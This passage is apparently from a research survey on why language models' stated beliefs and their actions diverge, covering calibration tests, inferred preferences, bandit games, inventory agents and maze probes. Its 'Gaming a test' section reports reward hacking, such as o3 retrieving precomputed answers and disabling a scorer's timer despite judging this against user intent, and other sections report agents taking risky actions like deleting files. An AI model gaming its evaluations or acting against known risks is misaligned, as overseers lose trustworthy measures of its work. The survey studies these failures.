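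Watching her for longer helps only up to a point. If she scans one patient at 10% and declines to scan a similar one at 30%, no single threshold fits and she is probably confused. If she scans everyone above a stated 10%, she may think that missing a case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Or her real credences may be twice the ones she states, with a threshold of 20%, so that missing a case is only four times as bad. Either way she would state the same figures and scan the same patients. (Savage's theorem leaves a similar ambiguity between how likely rain is and how much prizes are worth when it rains.)

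### Testing a stated belief without knowing the preferences

Some patterns of choice are inconsistent with a stated belief no matter what the chooser wants. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* derives two tests from this idea. Both check whether a "near-rational" agent that really believed the stated probabilities could make the same choices.

A near-rational agent mostly does what its beliefs and preferences recommend, but with some randomness or inertia. Let x be the evidence about a patient, θ the truth about whether the patient is sick, and u(a, θ) the utility of action a when the truth is θ. The agent's expected utility from an action is

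EU(a) = Σ P(θ | x) × u(a, θ), summed over the possible truths

The agent then picks a list of probabilities q, one for each action, that maximises

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q), summed over the actions

and draws its action at random from that list. C is a strictly convex function, which means that a blend of two different lists always costs less than the average cost of the two. One common choice of C gives an agent that picks the better of two actions 50% of the time when they are equally good, 73% of the time when one is better by 1 unit and 95% of the time when it is better by 3. Another choice penalises departures from a default policy, which gives an agent that abandons its habits only when there is enough to gain.

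The definition allows utility to depend on the action and the truth, but not directly on the evidence. Without this restriction, any behaviour would count as rational. For example, a model that treated only patients with odd-numbered records could be explained as preferring to treat those patients.

The sufficiency test requires that, among patients with the same stated probability, the agent's choices carry no further information about who is sick. This follows from the definition, because if the stated probability is the agent's real belief, such patients have the same expected utilities and the agent is equally likely to treat each of them. The monotonicity test requires choices to shift in one direction as the stated probability rises. With more than two actions, they must shift towards the actions whose value depends most on the patient being sick.

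Here are two invented sets of data, each with 100 patients at every stated probability.

| Data set | Stated probability | Treated | Sick among treated | Sick among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 20% | 10 | 8 of 10 | 12 of 90 |
| Informed | 50% | 50 | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Informed | 80% | 90 | 78 of 90 | 2 of 10 |
| Erratic | 20% | 10 | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Erratic | 50% | 60 | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
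| Erratic | 80% | 30 | 24 of 30 | 56 of 70 |

Both models state perfectly calibrated probabilities. The informed model fails the sufficiency test because, among patients it gives a 50% chance of being sick, those it treats are mostly sick. It must be using information that its stated probability leaves out. The erratic model passes that test, since treated and untreated patients are equally likely to be sick at each stated probability. But it fails the monotonicity test, because it treats patients more often as the probability rises to 50%, then less often as it rises further to 80%.

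The researchers applied the tests to four clinical tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They used GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, a model gave the probability of the condition in one conversation. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

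All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, even after the stated probabilities were recalibrated. To measure the failures, the researchers predicted who was sick from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama. The paper calls the discrepancies small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but on heart disease the reduction was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1.

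Noise and rounding may explain part of this without any irrationality. A model's estimate can vary from one conversation to the next, and two noisy estimates usually predict better than one. If the model forms a fresh estimate when it decides, its action adds information to the estimate it reported, even though it acted on its credence at the time. Rounding has a similar effect. If a model reports both 62% and 68% as 65% but treats only the patient at 68%, its choices contain information that its reports leave out.

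The models did better on monotonicity. Choices shifted steadily with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations, and six more were borderline. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition, and the violation was small.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a model reports its real beliefs. A model that picks its reports and actions at random, independently of each other and of the patient, passes the sufficiency test because its actions carry no information. So does a model that makes the same choice for every patient. A model that reports exactly half its real credence can pass both tests. Halving keeps the patients in the same order and loses no information, so the model behaves the same as an honest model with a lower threshold. The paper proves that no test of beliefs, choices and outcomes in a single task can check more than these two conditions without assumptions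 about utility. It describes a pass as closer to failing to falsify the report than to confirming it.

### Inferring what a model prefers

If we accept a model's stated probabilities, we can work backwards from its choices to its preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with the same models and clinical tasks. They assumed that a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral each have a fixed cost. With a stated probability of p, the expected costs are

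- diagnosing the condition: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed case
- deferring: cost of a deferral

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. The best policy is to rule the condition out when its probability is below 12.5%, defer between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose it above 50%. The researchers looked for the penalties that made each model's decisions most probable, allowing for some randomness. Only the ratios between the penalties matter, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged.

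The inferred costs matched between 61% and 82% of each model's decisions. The costs the models stated when asked directly matched only 24% to 58%. The models often overstated how much more weight they gave to a missed case than to a false alarm. The comparison favours the inferred costs because they were derived from the decisions. Even so, the costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched only 24% of its decisions, which is worse than guessing at random among the three actions.

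The researchers then told the models which costs to use. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* summarises the outcome as a tendency for models to revert to their own preferences, but Yamin and colleagues report a more mixed result. The inferred costs usually moved towards the user's. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to end up close to the target. With minimal reasoning it tended to stop short, while Llama tended to overshoot. The costs moved away from the target 12.5% of the time for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% with minimal reasoning and more often still for DeepSeek-R1. Holding on to its own preferences would explain why a model stopped short, but not why it overshot or moved the wrong way, so some of these errors look more like confusion about how to apply the costs.

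It is also doubtful that the models had settled preferences to revert to. When the prompt included a model's own earlier probability estimate, the model deferred less, as if its preference for deferring had weakened. Fixed preferences shouldn't have changed, because the patient was the same and the estimate came from the same model. The share of decisions that fit the inferred preferences also rose, from 75% to 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and from 73% to 95% for DeepSeek-R1. One explanation is that the models could follow a consistent decision rule all along, but often didn't form or use a definite probability until the prompt included one. If so, the apparent preference for deferring was partly a failure to use an estimate.

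The method also depends on the model's stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues checked that random errors in these probabilities would barely change the inferred costs. But a consistent distortion could change them a lot. For example, if a model reports half its real credence, the method will exaggerate how much weight the model gives to missed cases, as with the doctor.

Other studies disagree about how much weight to give such inferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) checks whether a model's choices satisfy the conditions for having a utility function, and broadly supports treating models as agents with stable preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these checks as useful for diagnosing a trained system, but not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. The theory behind the checks concerns one agent choosing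 within explicit budgets, and it is unclear what the equivalent is for a model that responds to prompts with text. A utility function can also fit one kind of choice and not another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind, but the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

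### Fixing both the preferences and the right answer

Another approach specifies the costs in the prompt and uses problems with a known correct probability. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives a model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asks about a new case. The model states a probability in one conversation. In others, it decides whether to label the case positive under nine pairs of costs, which put the threshold at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.

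The paper measures how much worse the model's choice is than the best one, calculating all expected losses with the correct probability. It divides this regret into two parts:

- belief loss = loss from the choice that the stated probability recommends − loss from the best choice
- optimisation residual = loss from the actual choice − loss from the choice that the stated probability recommends

Suppose the correct probability that a case is positive is 40%. A false alarm loses 3 points and a missed case loses 7, so the threshold for labelling a case positive is 30%. Labelling this case positive loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points on average, and labelling it negative loses 0.4 × 7 = 2.8.

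| Stated probability | Choice | Belief loss | Optimisation residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Negative | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | Negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | Positive | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the top row, the model acts sensibly on a bad estimate. In the middle row, it has the right estimate and doesn't follow it. In the bottom row, the choice is better than the stated probability would justify, which suggests the model used a different belief when it decided.

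When the cases had no features or only one, several frontier models had zero regret at every threshold if they could reason first, including GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. These models' regret on harder cases came mostly from inaccurate beliefs, though some of those beliefs may have come from a different but reasonable reading of the data. The probabilities treated as correct assumed that only the *number* of features present mattered, which the prompt didn't mention. Belief loss fell when the researchers scored the models against a rule based on which features were present.

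Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had large optimisation residuals even on the easiest cases. To find out why, the researchers gave it the probability and asked only for the choice. It reliably chose the best action with medium reasoning, but only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. The model didn't have to form a belief in this test, so the remaining errors must come from how it applied the costs. These errors are the best evidence here of plain irrationality, although a model that gave the stated costs too little weight could make some of them.

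These results make it more likely that strong models can adopt a user's preferences. GPT-5.5 exactly followed nine different pairs of costs when the problem was simple and it had time to reason. The clinical study used older models, and its medical setting may also have brought out attitudes to missed diagnoses that a table of unnamed features would not.

### Stated reasons and revealed weights

A simpler approach would be to ask a model why it made a choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether the answers are accurate. Models chose between two options that differed on four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In one set of problems, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to the treatment. The model reported its choice and which attribute had mattered most.

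The researchers then used 400 other problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. The "driver" is the attribute that contributes most in favour of the predicted choice. Across four families of models, these weights correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the models named the driver only 61.0% of the time.

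Some of the disagreement may come from how the question is worded. Suppose a model's weight is 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for adherence. If one drug is a level better on efficacy and two levels better on adherence, the contributions are 1.2 and 1.6, so adherence is the driver. The study would count "efficacy" as the wrong answer, even though the model weighs efficacy most heavily and that is a reasonable reading of "most important". Disagreement may also depend on how close the top two contributions are. In a related analysis, the stated reason differed from the driver in 42% of cases when they were nearest to each other and in 11% when they were furthest apart.

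A further experiment suggests that the weights are nevertheless a better guide than the stated reasons. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the attribute that the weights identified as the driver from the description changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute that the model had named. The models weren't naming attributes at random, since they almost never named an irrelevant one such as the symmetry of the packaging. But when a model's choice seems to contradict its credence, we can't tell from its stated priorities whether the choice was a mistake.

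### Gaming a test

Some agents skilfully do what they were told not to do. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many examples, mostly from OpenAI's o3. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked o3 to write a program that would do a calculation quickly. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned it. It also disabled a function that the scorer needed to time the calculation. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

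Some cases may occur because the model doesn't know what the user wants, but that can't easily explain this one. On some tasks, o3 consistently replied that its exploit was what the user wanted. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent replication, found reward hacking in all ten runs of one task and considered the possibility that o3 had misunderstood the instructions. But when METR added an explicit instruction not to cheat on that kind of task, it made almost no difference. In a version that described the work as helping scientists and having real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

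If an agent values a high score and gives little weight to what the user intended, cheating is its best response. It may have accurate beliefs about the task, the scorer and the user, and act on all of them. In that case, the fifth premise of the argument from self-knowledge to rational action, that the agent chooses according to the intended utilities, would be false. METR favours this kind of explanation, and describes the models as apparently misaligned with the user's goals rather than unable to understand them.

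One way to test this is to give models more time to think. More reasoning should reduce cheating if it is a reflex, because the model can reconsider, and increase it if it serves a goal, because the model can find ways to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared low and high reasoning effort in eight settings, such as a sales job in which a model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. All six models in the comparison cheated more often, on average, with high effort, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The results for the two Claude models are harder to interpret, because they cheated at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it.

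Training matters more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The trained models cheated between 32% and 170% more often. The increase was much larger in programming tasks, which were common in the training, than in other tasks. This is consistent with either a learned goal of scoring well or a set of habits that happened to earn high scores. As METR points out, a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so it may only be repeating what worked in training. On one programming task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. It might have been pursuing a high score and wrongly believed the file was there, or it might have been following a habit.

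Reward hacking has continued in newer models, but its frequency varies widely. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable, and notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found reward hacking rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. It also found that more of the eight models it tested tended to cheat on harder tasks, as one would expect if models cheat when they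 can't get the score honestly.

Even o3's ten "no" answers don't show that it acted against its own judgement, because they concern what the user intended. Davidson's weak-willed man judges that it would be better to stay in bed and gets up anyway, but o3 was never asked which course it judged better. A burglar who agrees that the owner would object isn't weak-willed, and he may be rational.

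## Why do agents that can state the right move make another?

To reproduce the case of Davidson's weak-willed man, an experiment needs an agent that judges which move is best before it acts. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, calculate the best move in a simple game and then play. Gemma usually calculated the best move correctly but usually played a different one. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. It is a narrower category than the belief-action gap, because a model can act against its credences without having worked out what it should do.

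### A room full of buttons

The game is a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons. Each button gives random rewards around an average that the player doesn't know. A player tempted to keep pressing the button that has done best so far may miss a better one they have hardly tried.

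A standard rule for this problem is called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". Each button gets a score, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the player presses the button with the highest score. In the paper's worked examples, the bonus after n presses is √(1/n). (The full rule also makes the bonus grow slowly with the total number of presses, so that the player never gives up on a button entirely.) Here is one step in an invented game:

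| Button | Presses so far | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 9 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Red | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Green | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Yellow | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

Blue has the best average, but green has a higher score because the player has pressed it only once. Yellow has an infinite score because the player has never pressed it, so the player should press yellow next.

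Schmied and colleagues had Gemma play 64 games of 50 button presses each, telling it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it calculated to have the highest score really did, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. They called a press of that button "optimal", and a press of the highest-scoring button Gemma had already tried "greedy".

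Gemma reasoned correctly 87% of the time but acted on that reasoning in at most about a quarter of those cases. According to the paper, after reasoning correctly it made the optimal press 21% of the time and the greedy one 58% of the time. These may be shares of all presses, in which case the optimal share after correct reasoning was 24%.

A press can count as greedy only while some button remains untried. Once the player has tried every button, the highest-scoring button among those tried is also the highest-scoring overall, so pressing it counts as optimal. In the table, pressing green would count as greedy, although blue has the better average. So Gemma's mistake was mainly a failure to try new buttons. Neglecting one button can lead to the same mistake dozens of times in a game, so the 58% may come from far fewer separate lapses.

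Gemma 2 27B also left some buttons untried in ordinary games, where it wasn't asked to calculate UCB scores. It tried an average of 6.5 buttons out of ten, and about nine out of twenty. When the researchers made it try every button first, it did almost as well as the UCB rule.

Sticking to familiar buttons doesn't always reduce the total reward. With twenty buttons, the two larger Gemma models earned more than the UCB rule over 50 presses, which were too few for the rule's heavy exploration to raise its total. A model that aimed only to maximise reward might therefore have a reason to ignore the scores it had calculated. But Gemma was told to act on those scores, so this would explain its choices only if it prioritised reward over the instructions.

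*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons on Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model. Qwen's reasoning was correct on 13.7% of steps. When it was correct, Qwen acted on it 41.6% of the time, not much more than the third expected from random pressing. Qwen's main problem was therefore working out the right move, rather than acting on it. Both models date from 2024 and are small by today's standards, so we can't infer from these figures how current agents behave.

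### Seeing a problem and paying for it

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested newer models on a longer task, in which an agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week the agent receives noisy information about demand, suppliers, freight rates, a port, product quality and a canal. Any of these can go wrong, and the agent can't observe the problem directly. It then places an order and writes down its reasons. Shipping a unit by sea takes three weeks and costs at least $4 at normal freight rates, while air freight takes one week and costs $15. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

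An agent can lose money here by missing a problem or by responding badly to one. Some earlier tests couldn't separate these two failures because they compared agents with a program that could see the hidden facts. Deb and Krishnan's reference program receives only the weekly information the agent receives. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the action that is cheapest on average.

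The researchers also ran a simple program that restocks to a fixed level and ignores all the warning signs. They then scored each agent as

skill = (cost of simple program − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of simple program − cost of reference program)

In one case, the simple program cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Sonnet cost $562 less than the simple program, and the reference program cost $2,169 less, so Sonnet's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the agent would have saved money by ignoring every warning.

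To measure detection separately, a second model read the agent's written reasons each week and listed the problems it had named. These were the results over 50 simulated histories:

| Model | Problems noticed | Average delay in weeks | Skill | Ran short in weeks with a diagnosed problem | Ran short in weeks with an undiagnosed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
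| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

All four models detected most problems quickly, and the two with the worst scores were the quickest. Late detection therefore can't explain why the models' costs differed so much.

Deb and Krishnan's "knowing-doing rate" is how often an agent ran short in the weeks when it had diagnosed the problem. This is a poor measure of failing to act, because even air freight arrives a week after it is ordered, so no order placed after a diagnosis can prevent a shortage in the same week. The models also ran short more often when they had diagnosed the problem than when they had missed it, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge this, and they don't use the rate to rank the models.

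The skill scores are better evidence, but they don't isolate the knowing-doing gap either. The reference program is given the exact probability that each problem starts and how long it tends to last, while the agents get only a description in words. An agent can correctly write that the port is congested but not know how many more weeks the congestion will last, which it needs to know to order well. This difference in information is a weaker explanation for why two models did worse than a program that ignored the port.

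The agents' written reasons show what went wrong in particular cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on the way, even though they were stuck behind the blockage. The reference program kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. In another, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a two-week canal closure. It then paid for air freight, locked in freight rates for four weeks and ordered 80 units, although it needed only about 20 a week and had 117 on the way.

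Sonnet knew the port was blocked but reasoned badly from that diagnosis to an order, then placed the order its reasoning recommended. It didn't state the right order and then place another. GPT-5.4 left some options unused, such as inspecting deliveries when it had noted quality problems, but it had the best score, so some of this restraint may have been sensible. A model can therefore know what is wrong without knowing what to do about it, and the test directly measures only the first.

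### Dividing regret in two

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the fault inside the model. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a small maze drawn in text, choosing one of four directions at each step. It had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole maze, the model's position and whether it had the key.

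The researchers couldn't observe the model's beliefs or preferences directly, so they estimated both. For beliefs, they trained probes to read from the model's activations its position, whether it had the key and whether it had opened the door. Together the probes give a probability for each possible state of the game, which the paper treats as the model's belief. For preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which here looks for the values of the game's states that make the model's actual choices most probable. The clinical study inferred penalties from diagnoses in a similar way.

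They could then calculate the regret of each move. If we average over the states the model might be in, this divides into two parts:

- belief-action gap = value of the best single move given the belief − value of the actual move
- value of perfect information = value of choosing the best move in each state − value of the best single move given the belief

Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is in cell P and a 30% chance that it is in cell Q, and it can move up or right.

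| Move | Value in P | Value in Q | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Right | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |

An agent that knew its position would move up in P and right in Q, and average 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. If our agent moves right, its regret is 9.4 − 5.2 = 4.2. Of this, 7 − 5.2 = 1.8 is the belief-action gap, because moving up would average 7 under the agent's own belief. The other 9.4 − 7 = 2.4 is the value of perfect information, which the agent couldn't have gained by choosing a different move.

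Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities before and after the model reasoned about each move. For the "before" figures, they made it choose immediately.

| Decisions | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.681 → 0.582 |
| 2,465 where every probe was right both times | 0.514 → 0.288 | 0.163 → 0.266 | 0.676 → 0.554 |
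| 762 in states left out of the probes' training | 0.316 → 0.199 | 0.384 → 0.472 | 0.700 → 0.670 |

After the model reasoned, its moves fitted the decoded beliefs much better, but those beliefs were less certain. Their entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over different states, rose from 1.494 to 2.085. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model more consistent without giving it a more definite belief about where it is.

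### How far can we trust the estimates?

Both parts of this calculation rest on estimates, and errors in them could produce much of the result.

The values are fitted to the model's own moves, so the gap partly measures how good that fit is. If the values predicted every move perfectly, and the probes were certain and correct, there would be no gap. Before reasoning, the values predicted 29.2% of moves in new states, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. After reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. The model may therefore have had no stable preferences to violate before reasoning, and some of the fall in the gap may mean only that its moves became more systematic.

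The beliefs decoded by the probes are also doubtful. In states left out of their training, the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. But the prompt, which gives the model's position, is still available after reasoning. The probes read only three tokens at each point, and the last three tokens of the reasoning may contain less about the current position and more about the next move. In a separate analysis, the researchers asked the model directly about its situation at different stages of its reasoning. It became slightly more certain around the time it settled on a move, and about 83% of its answers were right both before and after.

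The gap can also shrink just because the agent becomes less certain. In the two-cell example, suppose the belief shifts from 70% and 30% to 50% and 50%. Moving up is now worth 5 on average and moving right is worth 6. The agent still moves right, as it did before, but its belief-action gap has fallen from 1.8 to zero.

The gap also fell in the cases where every probe identified the right state, so outright errors by the probes can't fully explain the drop. But the probes' predictions became less certain in those cases too. Total regret fell in all three groups, though by only about 4% in the states that the probes weren't trained on. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the probes show what someone can decode from a model, not what it believes, and that the fitted values may not be the model's real ones. Their results make it likely that reasoning leads to more orderly choices, but we can't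 tell from them how much of the original disorder came from ignoring beliefs.

In the three clearest examples, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These examples don't depend on either estimate, but the paper uses them only as illustrations, not to estimate how often this happens.

### When does the model decide?

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. The average probability it gave to the move it would eventually make rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The researchers defined the commitment point as the moment after which the model's preferred move never changed. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

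The model had often settled on a move well before its reasoning stated the choice. Among 753 decisions where it explicitly committed to a move in its reasoning, the move it picked when forced to choose had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Its preference grew in the same way in the text before it first mentioned that move, so it wasn't just repeating a move it had already mentioned.

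The model's preferred move changed 682 times in this part of the study, but the accuracy of its answers about its current situation changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where it switched from a good move to a bad one, it answered all the questions correctly. The questions covered things like whether it had the key, but the difficult part of a maze is planning a route, so a model can answer them correctly and still misjudge the way to the door.

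One experiment tested whether the prompt or the reasoning controlled the choice by combining the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another. When forced to choose, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. Another test added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

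Editing the activations had much less effect. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random vector did. Even replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision produced that decision's move only 20.8% of the time. In other experiments, by contrast, steering substantially changed how often Gemma abstained.

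The researchers chose the place to edit because they could read from it how decided the model was. That is different from which move it had decided on, so it's not very surprising that editing there failed to redirect the move. The model could also still use the rest of its reasoning, which they had not edited. The transplants show that the reasoning text strongly influences the move, but the edits don't rule out an equally strong influence from activations elsewhere.

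### Dangerous commands and a hidden piece

An agent can also judge an action dangerous when asked about it and then take that action during a task. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds three tests from 328 simulated cases in which an agent did something risky, such as deleting a user's files without checking whether they mattered. In the first test, a model reads a short description of the action and says whether it is risky. In the second, it judges the full record of what the agent did. In the third, it takes over just before the risky step and continues the task.

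The models recognised the danger in over 98% of the short descriptions and in 60% to 88% of the full records, but continued safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. The gap between judging the records and acting safely was no smaller in more capable models, although all the models tested dated from 2023 to early 2025.

The study's design widens the measured gap between knowledge and behaviour. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that replied "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. The study also used situations in which agents had already behaved badly, and a model passed the third test only if its behaviour got the highest possible safety rating. The 98% figure therefore probably overstates what the models knew, and the pass rates for safe behaviour don't measure how they act on ordinary tasks. Still, the same model often judged a record risky and then did something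 risky in the same situation. A general tendency to say "yes" wouldn't fully explain this, because the models didn't say "yes" to every record.

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) used a version of chess in which a player wins by capturing the piece that secretly holds royal status, and players can move that status from one piece to another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave its move and its probabilities for which opposing piece was royal in the same reply. In 62 cases it captured a piece that it had given a probability above 50% of being royal, and the piece was royal in one of them.

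Those 62 captures fit the model's stated beliefs, so they show poor calibration rather than a belief-action gap. A better test of consistency is the 91 captures where the model had named at least two possible locations. In 73.6% of them, it took a piece on a square it hadn't listed. Those captures weren't necessarily mistakes, because taking an ordinary piece can be good chess. In one game, the model gave a piece no chance of being royal, took it for tactical reasons, and won because the piece was royal. Joshi also found no method that reliably beat giving every piece an equal chance, so the model may have had little information to go on. The study is more useful for showing that a model can state a belief alongside a move that has little to do with it.

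### What produces the gap?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence is best for habit. Schmied and colleagues took records of button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The smallest Gemma model, with two billion parameters, then chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another had given higher rewards. Because the researchers controlled how often each press appeared, we can be fairly confident that repetition caused this "frequency bias". They think the bias comes from training on text, which rewards a model for continuing patterns. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time, so frequency bias can't explain why it states the right move and makes another. It had the greedy habit instead. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found another habit, a preference for particular letters when the moves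 were labelled A and B.

A model may also have the information it needs to choose well but not use it. The best evidence comes from the strategic games, where the prompt stated the payoffs, so nobody had to infer the model's values. Llama 3.1 70B played repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed tendency to choose A or B, and got only 34% of the way from random play to the best possible play. The researchers decoded the model's estimate of that tendency from its activations and calculated the best reply to it. Playing that reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games, for all three models tested.

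The probe may have worked out part of the estimate itself. An opponent's tendency is close to the share of past rounds in which it chose A, and a probe trained on the record of the game, without the model, estimated this nearly as well. But the models also did worse than they would have by playing the best reply to the estimates they stated in words, which didn't depend on a probe. Putting the decoded estimates in the prompt changed the models' moves more than steering the activations did, but it didn't reliably improve their results. So access to the estimate wasn't the only problem. The models also seem to have had trouble working out the best reply, and the prompt had told them to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

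Reasoning before answering can help a model use what it knows. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models call a tool on tasks that always need one. It took the share of tasks on which a model recognised the need but didn't act correctly, and subtracted the share on which it acted correctly without recognising the need. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for a version of Qwen3 235B that answers directly and 2.0 points for a version that reasons first. Because the two kinds of mismatch cancel out in this measure, the reasoning version may be less consistent than its score suggests. Safety instructions had a similar effect on Tang and colleagues' agents, raising the share of cases in which DeepSeek-R1 continued safely from 16% to 69%. The instructions may have reminded the model of a danger it already knew about, or led it to prioritise safety over finishing the task.

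When a model states its belief in one conversation and acts in another, the separation can add to a mismatch between the two. This may have happened in the betting experiments, in Tang and colleagues' results and in the three collisions with walls. But separation can't explain Gemma's button presses, since Gemma wrote its calculation and its choice in one reply. The stock managers and the chess player also gave their beliefs and actions together.

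The evidence for early commitment is weaker. The maze study found that choices often settle long before the reasoning ends, so the model might ignore its later reasoning. But settling early is harmless if the choice is right, and a simple decision may need the rest of the reasoning only as a check. Adding one sentence could also reverse many choices, so the model was still responding to new text. Showing that early commitment causes bad moves would require evidence that delaying the choice improves them.

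The idea that training causes the gap has the least direct support. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers have done most of their safety training in conversations, so a model may learn to call a command dangerous without learning to avoid it when acting as an agent. More generally, training can reward good answers and completed tasks separately without checking that they agree. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made Gemma explore more, so training can change these habits. But they rewarded it for the results of its presses, not for following its own calculations. After such training, a model might make better choices but still ignore its own conclusions just as often.

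## What narrows the gap?

Researchers have tried to narrow the gap by changing the prompt, by training the model, and by taking the choice away from the model. Each remedy also tests an explanation of the gap. For example, if a model chooses differently once it has written down its confidence, it was probably using that confidence poorly before. But better choices alone don't show that the gap has narrowed, because a model can improve its choices without basing them more closely on its beliefs.

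### Changing the prompt

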